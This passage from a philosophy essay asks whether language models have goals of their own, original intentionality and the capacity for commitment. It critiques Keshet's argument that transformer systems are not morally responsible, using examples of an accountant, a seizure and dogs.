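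A defender of Suri and McClelland can say that what matters is what happens to a goal after it is acquired. The baker's daughter can weigh the bakery against other things she wants, keep pursuing it through bad years, or give it up and become a nurse. An agent that gets a goal in a user's message usually drops it when the session ends. This difference is real, but it concerns memory and organisation, and developers are already changing both.

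The argument also has to show that a system's states can't be about anything unless its goals are its own, and this step looks weak. An accountant may have no interest in her client's profits and pursue the client's goal because she was asked to, but her thoughts are still about the invoices. Teleosemantics does require that a state have a function, but on that theory training can provide one even if the system has no purposes of its own.

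### Commitments

Krzanowski thought that meaning requires a commitment to how things are. Keshet also connects the two, but his argument runs in the other direction:

1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can commit itself to what it does.
2. Such commitment requires original intentionality and the ability to regard one's actions as one's own.
3. Transformer-based systems have neither.
4. Therefore, they are not morally responsible.

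Keshet's example of behaviour without commitment is a person who hurts someone during an epileptic seizure. She caused the harm, but nobody blames her, because the movement didn't express a stance of hers. Keshet thinks a model's output doesn't express a stance either, because a program picks each token at random from a range of likely ones, and picking at random doesn't make the model an author.

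Keshet is right about randomness, but the models can work without it. Developers can set a model always to take the most probable token. It then gives the same answer every time, and Keshet would still deny that it had chosen anything. His case therefore depends on step 3, which he supports with Searle's argument, Harnad's grounding problem and the observation that training rewards models for predicting tokens. He gives readers who already reject those arguments no new reason to accept step 3.

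One also can't use Keshet's argument to show that models lack original intentionality because they lack commitments. Even if commitment requires original intentionality, a system might have original intentionality without making any commitments. Dogs seem to be an example. A dog can't promise anything or answer for its conduct, but it can believe that its dinner is in the kitchen. If having thoughts required making commitments, dogs and babies would have no thoughts.

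Commitment may still matter for the more demanding states people have in mind when they ask whether a machine *asserts* what it says. Keshet remarks that a model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and defend breaking them in another, without the capacity to reconcile the two. People contradict themselves too, but a friend who points this out can expect them to withdraw one of the statements and remember doing so. A model that reads both statements in one conversation can often withdraw one too, but in a new conversation with no saved notes, it may defend the statement it withdrew.
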